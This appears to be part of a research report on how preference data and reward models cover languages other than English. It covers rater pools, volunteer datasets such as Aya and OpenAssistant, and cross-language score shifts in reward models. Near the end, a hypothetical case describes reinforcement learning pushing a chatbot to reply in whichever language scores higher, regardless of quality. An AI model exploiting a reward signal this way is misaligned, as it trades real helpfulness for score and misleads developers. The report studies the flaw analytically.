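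All of these figures date from 2022 to 2025, so they don't show who rates answers for the chatbots people use in late 2026. The raters may still work mostly in English, or developers may have widened their pools considerably. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, but job adverts don't show how the raters are divided by language. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that companies should share preference data openly, and observed that this did not seem to be standard practice. They also suggested that an independent organisation could build such a dataset, with a wider range of people deciding what goes into it. Such an organisation could publish who its raters were without revealing anything about a company's users.

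### Why the pools stayed English

One reason is that researchers could only check judgements of text they could read. OpenAI screened applicants by comparing their rankings and the content they flagged as sensitive with its researchers' choices. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on each. It also graded the answers applicants wrote to delicate prompts, looking for an average of 6 out of 7. To screen Hindi raters this way, OpenAI would have needed researchers who could rank and grade Hindi answers.

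The work also depended on frequent contact between the companies and their raters. OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic talked to its core group daily on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small to make communication easier. But a small team can't cover many languages, because spreading 40 people over the 36 languages in OpenAI's list would leave about one rater for each, with nobody to compare that person's judgements against.

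NVIDIA avoided this problem by paying a specialist vendor. The company required raters to justify their choices in English, which probably also let it check work in languages its staff couldn't read.

Cost is another obstacle, especially for languages with few prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. NVIDIA wanted three to five people per sample, and it ended up with about 170 samples in Indonesian, the language with the fewest. Someone still had to find Indonesian raters, test them and explain the rules. The same preparation cost far less per judgement in English, where it covered more than 32,000 samples.

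A shortage of people who speak other languages is a weaker explanation. OpenAI already employed Bangladeshis and Filipinos, and NVIDIA's vendor had found many programmers in Egypt and India. Reading Arabic doesn't by itself make someone a good rater of Arabic answers, but the programmers in Egypt would have been a sensible place to start looking. These pools stayed English partly because the companies assigned English work to multilingual people.

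The choice of prompts reinforced this, because NVIDIA sampled multilingual prompts roughly in proportion to each language's share of ShareGPT. Languages that were rare in those early conversations stayed rare or dropped out. In the English parts of the dataset, the guidelines told raters to flag and skip any task that required fluency in another language, so even an Egyptian programmer would have had to skip a question in Arabic.

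### Working out the coverage ratio

To put a number on the mismatch, treat all languages other than English as one group. They account for 47.06% of the turns in WildChat and at most about 4% of OpenAI's data for InstructGPT:

47.06 ÷ 4 ≈ 12

Languages other than English therefore had about 12 times as large a share of this chatbot traffic as of the data, while English's share of the traffic was about 0.55 times its share of the data. If English really made up 99% of the data, the ratio for other languages would be about 47 instead of 12, so the classifier's errors alone could change it fourfold.

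For NVIDIA's dataset, the same calculation gives 47.06 ÷ 19.9, or about 2.4. That is much better, but the ratios come from different companies, so they don't show that either company changed its practice.

The InstructGPT ratio of 12 compares data that came mostly from OpenAI's own customers, before ChatGPT existed, with people who used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. If those earlier customers wrote almost entirely in English, the data may have matched the traffic of the time quite well, with a ratio close to 1. The ratio of 12 measures how much the user base changed afterwards, and does not prove that OpenAI neglected the users it had at the time. The effect on later users depends on how much old data, or new data with a similar mix, OpenAI kept using.

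The units don't match either. WildChat's figure counts turns, while OpenAI's counts prompts, including many that no rater saw. The choice of log makes an even bigger difference:

| Source of traffic share | Share not in English | Ratio, InstructGPT (4%) | Ratio, InstructGPT (1%) | Ratio, NVIDIA (19.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, turns | 7.65% | 1.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, turns | 22% | 5.5 | 22 | 1.1 |
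| WildChat, turns | 47.06% | 12 | 47 | 2.4 |
| WildChat, conversations | 54% | 13.5 | 54 | 2.7 |
| Google, conversations, April 2026 | about 66% | 16.5 | 66 | 3.3 |

InstructGPT's ratio is above 1 in every row, so the direction of the gap is fairly certain, though its size is not. NVIDIA's dataset looks anywhere from generous to badly skewed, depending on the row. Of the five sets of figures, Google's are the best guide to recent users, and they suggest that other languages would need more than three times their present share.

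Grouping these languages also hides large differences between them. The next table divides each language's share of traffic by its share of all of NVIDIA's samples. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Language | Share of NVIDIA's samples | Ratio using WildChat's turns | Ratio using Google's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.1% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chinese | 6.0% | 2.2 | – |
| Korean | 2.1% | – | 2 |
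| Spanish | 2.0% | 1.3 | 6 |
| French | 2.0% | 1.7 | – |
| Russian | 1.2% | 9.7 | – |
| Portuguese | 1.1% | – | 5 |
| Arabic | 0% | – | no finite value |
| Turkish | 0% | – | no finite value |

Spanish looks almost fairly represented compared with WildChat, which had few Latin American users, but severely underrepresented compared with Google's traffic. Russian has the highest ratio in the WildChat column, but WildChat had unusually many users in Russia. The choice of log hardly matters for Arabic and Turkish, which have no finite ratio because there were zero judgements in either language.

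Even the ratio of 2.4 is probably a little too low. Raters in the multilingual part tended to find the two answers about equally good, while those in the English parts more often clearly preferred one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which were older and simpler, led to answers closer in quality. NVIDIA includes ties in the dataset but doesn't use them to train reward models, so other languages probably make up less than 19.9% of the pairs that a reward model learns from.

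A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee enough data, either. German has a ratio of about 1.1 against WildChat, based on some 500 samples. None of them involve serious programming, because the guidelines had multilingual raters skip tasks that required it and the code part of the dataset is in English. The dataset therefore has no judgments of the kind of question a developer asks when describing a bug in German.

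## Datasets built by volunteers in many languages

Volunteers have written chatbot training data in many languages that the companies' rater pools left out. Volunteers for one project, Aya, wrote more examples in Malagasy than in any other language, and only about 2% of the examples are in English. However, they wrote good answers rather than choosing between answers, so the data can teach a model to respond in Malagasy but doesn't show which Malagasy answers people prefer. An earlier project, OpenAssistant, collected rankings of answers, but more than half of its turns are in English.

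### How Aya found and checked its volunteers

Cohere For AI, the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, collected Aya's data between June and December 2023. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that six volunteers served as regional leads, two each for Europe and Latin America and one each for Africa and Asia. The organisers invited people from these regions who were already active in open science projects. The leads then chose 84 language ambassadors, who had to be native speakers. Ambassadors recruited contributors and held sessions where people wrote examples together. Some languages had several ambassadors and others had none.

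Anyone fluent in a language could join, with or without knowledge of AI. At first, contributors had to sign in through Discord, a chat service little used in some countries. When the team also allowed Google accounts, registrations jumped in several new countries. Of all users, 46% used a mobile browser.

In total, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered. The dataset's data card lists 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, so probably about a third of those who registered contributed nothing that the team kept.

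Contributors could do three kinds of work. They could write a prompt and an answer from scratch, ideally about their own culture or region. In one Persian example, the question is how many nests the pigeon tower at Meybod, in Iran, has, and the answer is four thousand. They could also rate an existing example with a thumbs up or down and edit it. Or they could review someone else's edit, rating it from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better), and improve it further if they gave it less than 5.

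A leaderboard initially rewarded people mainly for quantity. Halfway through, the team introduced a score that also depended on other volunteers' ratings:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of examples a person edited, and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of examples the person wrote from scratch, and T₊ / T is the share of votes on those examples that were thumbs up. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 100 original examples with 80% approval would score 100 + 80 = 180. If the edits averaged 3, which means no noticeable difference, the edits would add nothing to the score.

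Contributions increased after this change, and answers became longer. The guidelines encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Longer examples tended to get more approval, but the correlation was weak, at 0.27.

### The Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection

The Aya Dataset contains 204,114 examples in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the examples from scratch. The other 65,270 are edited versions of existing examples, and two-thirds of those are revisions of examples that Aya volunteers had written. Because the dataset also keeps the originals, it has considerably fewer than 204,114 distinct questions.

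The Aya Collection is about 2,500 times larger than the Aya Dataset, with 513 million examples in 114 languages. Most of its content comes from two automated methods. In the first, a fluent speaker writes a template, such as "Generate an article for the given headline", and a program fills it with headlines and articles from an existing dataset. The team did this with 44 datasets. In the second, the team machine-translated 19 datasets into 101 languages.

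Translation gives small languages far more data, but the questions still come from the original English datasets, and translation introduces errors. For a separate test set, the team paid professionals to correct 200 translated prompts in each of six languages, who changed 41.0% of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5% in Russian. One prompt asked whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. Bleak is, but in the Spanish translation the choices became "discouraged" and "tired". The model that translated these prompts also translated the Collection's datasets, which are far too large to correct by hand.

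Developers may not use all of this material. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a chatbot model trained partly on Aya's data, reports that filtering reduced the templated part of the Collection to 18.9 million examples in 51 languages. People individually wrote or edited only about 0.04% of Aya's half a billion examples, so it is misleading to describe them all as coming from volunteers.

The volunteers preferred the examples written from scratch. About 81% of votes on these were thumbs up, compared with about 50% for xP3, an earlier multilingual collection built largely from templates. This supports the case for human writing, although the voters were judging the work of fellow volunteers, whom they may have known from the project's chat groups.

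### Who volunteered, and in which languages

The languages in the Aya Dataset have very different shares from those in WildChat:

| Language | Share of Aya examples | Share of WildChat turns |
|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 7.15% | – |
| English | 2.05% | 52.94% |
| Chinese | between 1% and 7.15% | 13.38% |
| Russian | at most 7.15% | 11.61% |
| Kurdish | 0.04% | – |

A dash means that WildChat's published table includes the language only under "Other", if at all. Malagasy has the most examples in Aya, at 7.15%, so no other language can have a larger share. Chinese must have at least about 1%, because the team drew test examples from it and did so only for languages with 2,000 or more original examples.

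English's share of WildChat is about 26 times its share of Aya. Aya's organisers intended a gap of this kind, since they asked people to concentrate on other languages. They set no quotas and people contributed as much as they liked, so the dataset has an unplanned difference between 14,597 examples in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish.

People use a chatbot when its answers are helpful, but a volunteer may join a dataset project because the answers in their language are bad. The Telugu ambassador, for example, wanted chatbots to understand Sathakam, a traditional genre of poetry, and the group added as many of these poems as it could find. Volunteer data can therefore reveal demand that doesn't appear in chatbot logs. It can't measure that demand, because a few determined people can produce thousands of examples in a language whose other speakers have never heard of the project.

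Events outside the project also affected the data. The Burmese group began with 35 volunteers, who withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar. The Armenian language ambassador left because of a conflict in Armenia. Wolof was not on the original list of 101 languages, but volunteers wrote enough in it for the team to include it.

Asia supplied 58.8% of contributions and Africa 27.4%. The remaining 13.8% came from Europe, Latin America and everywhere else, even though the organisers had assigned 42 of their 101 target languages to Europe. Singh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how much people valued their time and whether they thought existing technology served their language well, but did not test them.

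In many languages, a few people did most of the work. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had one person who did all the writing and editing. Peer review could hardly have worked in those two, since it requires other people working in the same language. When all of a language's data comes from one person, you can't distinguish that person's habits from those of other speakers.

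English had the most contributors, 130, though 95 of them used it as a second language. They produced about 4,200 examples (2.05% of the total), or 32 per person, so having many contributors did not guarantee many examples.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these skews can create a regional gap within a language. Their example is French data with plenty about the food and history of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. The Malay data contain no contributions in regional dialects widely spoken in parts of Malaysia. About 68% of registered users identified as male, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

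Some contributors also misunderstood the task. One person submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic but did not write them as questions or instructions. Many were a piece of text followed by its continuation. The platform had no way to correct an example filed under the wrong language. These problems matter most in small languages, where one person's mistakes can make up much of the data.

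### Good answers without a comparison

The Aya dataset is instruction data, however good its examples are. One Igbo example pairs a question about how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival with an answer. A model can learn to imitate that answer, including its vocabulary and level of detail. But if the model later writes two answers of its own, one stiff but complete and the other warmer but shorter, the Aya example doesn't show which answer Igbo speakers would choose, so it can't be used to train a reward model.

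The Aya dataset offers limited evidence about politeness. Many of its languages, including Yoruba and Japanese, have formal and informal ways to address someone, and the team let each contributor decide which to use. The dataset records that choice, but not whether other speakers would have found the alternative rude or just as good.

Aya's review process came close to collecting preferences, because reviewers compared edited examples with the originals. But the published dataset consists of prompts and answers with a language label. Editors could also change the prompt as well as the answer, in which case the original and edited answers respond to different questions.

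*CAPO* (2025) builds preference pairs from machine translations that people had corrected, treating each corrected version as the preferred answer and the raw translation as the rejected one. The pairs cover translation from English into eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. Developers could try something similar with Aya's edits where the prompt stayed the same, but edited answers were 25% longer on average, so a reward model might mostly learn to prefer length. Corrections also show which errors people fix, but less about which advice or tone they like.

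In 2024, researchers from the Aya project built multilingual preference data to train later Aya models. *CAPO* reports that none of the earlier multilingual preference datasets it cites, including Aya's, was publicly available. Outside developers could therefore use the volunteers' example answers but not the later preference comparisons.

### OpenAssistant's rankings

The non-profit group LAION led OpenAssistant, a project in which some volunteers wrote prompts, others replied as if they were the assistant, and others ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced most of the project's 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

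Several people ranked each set of replies, and the team merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method compares replies two at a time, accepts the strongest results first, and skips any later result that would create a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, because A beats B by two votes to one and everyone puts both above C.

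The merged ranking hides the third person's disagreement. If the first two rankers were from Spain and the third from Mexico, the merged Spanish-language ranking would follow the Spaniards' choice. The team merged rankings because individual preferences vary widely and it wanted a generally capable assistant. Like NVIDIA's filter for disagreement, merging can remove real regional differences along with the noise.

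The project's guidelines told volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, mark down replies without adequate warnings, and ignore their personal beliefs. The rankings therefore partly measure how well each reply followed these rules, as well as which reply the ranker liked.

The dataset's languages again reflect who heard about the project:

| Language | OpenAssistant turns | WildChat turns |
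|---|---|---|
| English | 56.02% | 52.94% |
| Spanish | 17.56% | 2.66% |
| Russian | 10.25% | 11.61% |
| Chinese | 4.08% | 13.38% |
| German | 3.87% | 1.30% |
| French | 3.28% | 3.42% |
| Other | 4.94% | 14.69% |

Zhao and colleagues calculated these shares. Singh and colleagues put OpenAssistant's English share at 42.8% but don't state whether they mean messages, turns or conversations. The two figures may also refer to different versions of the data.

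English leads in OpenAssistant because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the project widely. Spanish's share of OpenAssistant is 6.6 times its share of WildChat, but only about one and a half times its 12% share of Google's conversations. Arabic and Portuguese are underrepresented. Together they made up almost 13% of Google's conversations, but in OpenAssistant all the languages outside the top six, including these two, make up less than 5%.

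The volunteers had less varied backgrounds than you might expect from the number of languages. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The team advertised the survey on Discord, so it probably overrepresents the most active members. But a small number of heavy contributors wrote a significant share of the dataset, so the most active members also had the most influence on its content.

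Quality checks may also have worked better in English. The team banned people who pasted in text from ChatGPT and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Copied answers in other languages would have been harder to catch unless the team also searched for translations of these phrases. An automatic check of the moderators' work covered only English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, which account for over 83% of messages.

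OpenAssistant's volunteers compared answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT compared answers written by a model. Training a reward model on human writing may give it few examples of the mistakes that a chatbot makes, such as fluent but invented facts. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less consistently than OpenAI's. In one comparison, it raised a chat rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered a coding score from 0.20 to 0.15. The tests were largely in English, so they provide little evidence about whether the Spanish rankings improved answers in Spanish.

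Many conversations never reached the ranking stage. Of the 66,497 that volunteers started, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt with no reply, and 10,968 were complete. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the team used a lottery to choose which ones to continue.

### Community projects since 2025

According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, developers still rely on communities for multilingual data because they need native speakers to judge its quality. The languages covered depend on who takes part. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for models that process speech, covers English, German, Italian, French and Spanish because its volunteers, from seven European institutions, spoke those languages.

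Organisers can reduce this dependence by recruiting contributors themselves. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, had over 350 contributors in more than 65 countries. The organisers kept a list of volunteers and the languages they spoke, contacted those who had signed up for missing languages, and extended deadlines for them. When a submission failed the quality checks, they helped its creators improve it instead of rejecting it. They also offered every contributor authorship of the paper, which probably attracts researchers more than other speakers.

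Without such recruitment, a dataset may have only generic material for a language. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) collected text resembling what children hear and read in 45 languages. Researchers who knew the language led the work for most of them, but the text for 16 comes entirely from general-purpose multilingual sources. Like *Global PIQA*, *BabyBabelLM* contains no preference judgements.

Other recent projects do collect preferences. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where members of the public vote on chatbot answers. Most of the data are in French, but the team plans to add other European languages and aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. Visitors choose to take part, so their votes may still be unrepresentative. The team is considering asking them for optional details about themselves, which would make any skew easier to detect.

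Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) built *IndoPref*, a preference dataset written entirely by people and only in Indonesian, which has over 200 million speakers. They argue that most multilingual datasets are translated from English and often sound unnatural or miss the local culture. The people who judged *IndoPref* agreed strongly with one another.

To avoid relying on who volunteers, Meta's researchers recruited representative samples from five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of these 15,000 people varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. Better recruitment can't solve this problem, because people can't express a preference for something different if the answers on offer are too alike. The team therefore changed how it generated the answers, then collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five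 countries and released them publicly. Aya has fewer examples, but its volunteers came from over a hundred countries.

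## How reward models score answers outside English

A reward model trained mostly on English judgements may still have to score answers in dozens of languages. Tests since 2024 have found two problems. Reward models pick the better of two answers less often in other languages than in English, and for some models the drop is large. They also score on different scales in different languages, so the same answer can get a much higher score in Hindi than in English. The usual tests miss the second problem because they only compare answers in the same language.

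### Turning an English test into 23 others

RewardBench tests pairwise accuracy in English on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating this test into 23 languages with Google Translate. (Their tables list 22, but Chinese appears in both simplified and traditional characters, which probably accounts for the difference.) People then checked the translations and removed prompts that contained several errors or made sense only in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon". The team also dropped some coding prompts that translate badly, including questions about Excel functions.

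That left 2,869 items per language:

| Category | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | Ordinary open-ended requests |
| Chat-Hard | 407 | Pairs in which the worse answer is hard to spot |
| Safety | 736 | Requests a chatbot should refuse, and harmless ones that sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | Maths and programming |

A fifth category, in German and Chinese only, asks which of two translations is better.

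The team selected 25 models to test, but the full results cover only 23. The models are either LLM judges, standard reward models, or chatbots that developers trained directly on preference pairs. These chatbots can serve as reward models because the amount by which training raised or lowered an answer's probability works as a score.

### How much accuracy drops

The LLM judges did about 3% worse on average than in English, and the largest drop among them was 6%. The other two types each dropped by more than 8% on average, and by more than 13% in the worst case. The comparison somewhat favors the judges because they include GPT-4 and models with 70 billion parameters or more, while most of the others have between 3 and 13 billion. Several of the small judges also scored only about 60% on the translated test, not far above guessing, so their scores had little room to drop.

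For the ten best models, the drop averaged 6.2 percentage points in Chat, 6.0 in Safety, 5.6 in Chat-Hard and 2.3 in Reasoning. Reasoning probably fell least because a calculation error is an error in any language. In Chat, the seven judges among the ten lost only 1.7 points on average, while the three other models lost 10.3, 20.4 and 20.8.

URM, the reward model that lost 20.8 points, has 8 billion parameters. Across all four categories, its accuracy ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish, while GPT-4 Turbo's ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The choice of model therefore matters more than the language for Spanish speakers, while both matter a great deal for Hebrew speakers.

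Apart from Arabic, M-RewardBench includes no African languages, so these figures don't cover Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. Hindi is its only South Asian language. Nearly all its languages belong to the top three of the six resource classes that Joshi and colleagues defined, so the drop could well be larger in languages with less text.

The labels also come from the English test. Before the filtering, native speakers agreed with the label on 84.1% of a sample of Hindi items, 86.7% of Indonesian ones and 80.0% of Spanish ones, and afterwards on 94% to 98%. Most of the disagreements were over Safety items, where the native speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. That is reasonable for a test of safety, but it means M-RewardBench measures how well a model reproduces an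 English preference in Hindi. If Hindi speakers prefer something else, a reward model that had learned their preferences would score lower.

### Newer models

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, a study of multilingual preference training, ran three newer models on M-RewardBench. The middle column below averages the six languages for which they give separate scores (German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese):

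| Model | Type | Six Western European languages | All 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Judge | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | Judge | 80.2% | 78.9% |

The best models have clearly improved. The Skywork model has only 8 billion parameters and its developers trained it on English preferences alone, yet it beats GPT-4 Turbo by almost five points. Zhang and colleagues don't give English scores, so the remaining gap to English is unknown. Averaging the scores in the table gives Skywork about 87.3% in the other 17 languages, 3.4 points below its average for the six Western European ones. For Qwen3.6, the judge, the difference is only 0.6 points. The reward model still loses more than the judge outside Western Europe, but two models are too few to show that reward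 models generally do.

### A test written for many languages

Son and colleagues object to translating a whole test by machine because translation can damage the answers the model has to compare, and because an English test contains no items about problems that only arise in other languages. Their own test, MM-Eval, has 4,981 items in 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician. One part asks about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order in six languages, the sort of question M-RewardBench had to leave out. Another tests whether an evaluator notices when an answer switches to a different language. The chat items come from rankings by OpenAssistant volunteers.

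The 12 evaluators that the team tested scored between 51% and 76%, with an average somewhat under 70%. Safety questions lowered many of the scores. Most evaluators did worse than guessing on them, and GPT-3.5 got just 8% right because it almost always chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. This fault occurs in any language, but it was worse in low-resource languages, where accuracy was 18.4% lower than in English on Safety and 12.8% lower on the language questions.

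On Reasoning, the evaluators did better in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues had a Qwen model write the maths solutions in every language, and they think its mistakes were easier to spot in low-resource languages. A model that writes bad Swahili can therefore make a reward model look good at judging Swahili. The same could happen in any test that uses answers written by a chatbot.

To see whether a high score on either test means that a reward model is better in practice, the team had five reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to competition maths questions in several languages. The models' MM-Eval scores predicted their success quite well (R² = 0.848), while their RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores barely predicted it. This evidence is weak because it covers only five models and one subject.

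MM-Eval also compares the scores that evaluators gave to intact and shuffled versions of reading tests. In languages with less text, intact tests scored lower than in English and shuffled tests scored higher, so the gap between them narrowed. One judge gave a shuffled test 1 point in English, explaining that the passage and the question were unrelated, but gave the same shuffled test 5 points in Amharic and praised the question for its clarity.

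Son and colleagues measure this with an index. They divide the score gap between good and bad texts in each language by the largest gap in any language, then average the results. If the gaps in three languages were 4, 3 and 1 points, the index would be (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67. An evaluator with the same gap in every language would score 1. The proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or more, while the open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

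Other studies also find that a judge's verdict depends on the language. They measure agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o judged the same content in different languages with a kappa of at most 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports values between 0.20 and 0.55 for its base judge on six tests, and notes that a judge could be consistent and still be wrong.

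Language models used as judges seem better at comparing answers than at grading them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes one study in which agreement with human raters averaged 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it graded them one at a time. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

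### Identical answers, different scores

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested how scores change when only the language changes. They used 100 items from each of the four M-RewardBench categories, in the original English and 22 other languages. Four LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models gave their usual scores, which the team rescaled to average them. The main comparison used only the worse answer of each pair, because the better answers' scores tended to cluster near the top.

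| Language | Judges' average (1–5) | Reward models' average (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The models tended to give higher scores in languages they know less well. Zhou and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl and by their average score. For reward models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.81, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. The relationship was weaker for the judges. Indonesian is one exception, because it has much less text on the web than English, yet the reward models scored it nearly as strictly.

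Two newer judges showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1-mini's average score on the Safety items differed by 0.63 points between the languages it scored highest and lowest, and Qwen3-32B's differed by 1.28 points, which is a large gap on a scale from 1 to 5.

The differences affect which answers pass when a developer sets a single cut-off for all languages. If answers must score above the median for all languages together, half of them pass. With the four reward models, the share that passed was on average 33 percentage points higher in the most accepted language than in the least accepted one, and 43 points higher in Chat-Hard.

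One of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better answer for 93% of the English Safety items and 87% of the Ukrainian ones, so by that measure it works well in both languages. But only 23% of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

One prompt was the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. The Skywork model ranked the two answers correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, a difference of 8.08 points. Any cut-off between those two scores would block the English version and allow the Ukrainian one. A test of pairwise accuracy would miss this difference because it would count both rankings as correct.

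In most of the combinations Zhou and colleagues tested, reward models picked the better of two answers more than 80% of the time, even though their scores shifted. But they overstate this result by describing accuracy as uniformly high across languages. In the Chat category, URM picked the better answer 97% of the time in English and 56% of the time in Hebrew.

### Why training on pairs allows this

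The pairwise loss, the formula that turns raters' choices into a reward model, depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose that a reward model r has learned to rank answers perfectly in every language. Now add a constant c(L) to all its scores in language L, with a different constant for each language:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(L)

If both answers in a pair are in the same language, the constant cancels:

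r′(x, y_preferred) − r′(x, y_rejected)
= [r(x, y_preferred) + c(L)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + c(L)]
= r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)

The difference is the same as before, so the probability and the loss are too. Here is an invented example with a constant of 3 for Hindi and 0 for English:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference | Loss | Answers above a cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
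| English | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | None |
| Hindi | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.31 | Both |

The loss is 0.31 whether the Hindi constant is 3, 0 or −50. Training adjusts the model only in directions that reduce the loss, so the same-language pairs don't push the constant towards zero. Its value is a by-product of pretraining and whatever else the model learned. The derivation explains how a shift can remain after training, but not why lower-resource languages get higher scores.

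More preference data of the usual kind therefore won't fix the problem. A hundred thousand Hindi pairs could make the reward model excellent at ranking Hindi answers and still leave undetermined the constant added to every Hindi score. Zhou and colleagues suggest language-balanced preference data as one remedy, but balance alone wouldn't be enough if both answers in each pair are in the same language.

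When the preferred answer is in language A and the rejected one is in language B, the difference between their scores includes c(A) − c(B), so this term affects the loss. Raters who read both English and Hindi could compare answers across the two languages, and training on their choices would put the scores on a common scale. The prompts would need to be chosen carefully, because someone who asks a question in Hindi will usually mark down an English answer for being in English. From such pairs, the model would mainly learn to match the language of the prompt.

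In practice, scores in different languages differ by more than a constant. Son and colleagues found that bad texts score higher in low-resource languages and good ones lower, so the scores are squeezed together as well as shifted. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison uses only the worse answers, whose scores squeezing would raise even without a constant shift. Their later analysis supports a mixture of shifting and squeezing. The standard deviation of individual items' scores is highest in English, at 5.92, and lowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. Unlike a constant shift, squeezing affects the pairwise loss because it shrinks the differences between scores.

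### When the shift does harm

The constant does not matter when a developer only needs to rank answers within one language. Zhang and colleagues rely on this to build preference pairs. They had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with the English-trained Skywork model, and paired the best answer with one well below the average. Adding ten points to every Danish score would not have changed the Danish pairs.

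An equal bonus for all Hindi answers doesn't change what the chatbot learns in reinforcement learning if every answer to a Hindi prompt is in Hindi. The best answer still scores highest, and the differences between scores, which training balances against a penalty for changing the chatbot too much, stay the same.

The constant does matter when developers apply a cut-off, as they do to filter harmful answers and to select training data. Averages can also mislead. A company that used the four judges to monitor its chatbot would conclude that the chatbot did better in Hindi (3.71) than in Italian (3.20), even if the answers were translations of each other.

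In the third case, the chatbot can choose the language of its reply. Many people in Delhi mix Hindi and English in one message, and a reply in either language would be natural. In the invented example, the worse Hindi answer scores 3.5 and the better English one 1.5. Under the formula, that difference of 2 means an 88% chance that a rater would prefer the worse answer. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards Hindi, whatever the quality of the answer.

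Zhou and colleagues warn of this but didn't test it. In their data the prompt and answer are always in the same language, so they can't tell how the same model would score a Ukrainian answer to an English prompt. Many reward models may have learned to penalise such mismatches.

The limited evidence from real training data is fairly reassuring. In one version of their method, Zhang and colleagues pooled answers to the same question in seven European languages and used the reward model's scores to choose the preferred and rejected answers. Each language supplied preferred and rejected answers at similar rates. The languages' average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points, while scores within a language typically varied by about 6. But all seven are Western European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Zhou and colleagues found most of them near the bottom of the range. The test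 didn't include Greek, Hindi or Hebrew, where you would expect problems.

A simple partial remedy is to shift the scores in each language so that every language has the same average. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this cut the gap between the most and least accepted languages from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. They estimated the corrections on the same answers they used to measure the gap, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new answers. The remaining gap, which no single number per language can fix, comes partly from differences in the spread of scores and partly from individual items that score unusually high or low in a particular language.

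### Is the model just unsure?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reward model gives higher scores when it is less certain. Its standard for a good answer would be vaguer in a language it handles less well, so a mediocre answer would score higher there than in a language it handles well.

To test this, they measured how improbable each answer was under the language model underlying the reward model. For each answer, they added up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Languages with more improbable answers also had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

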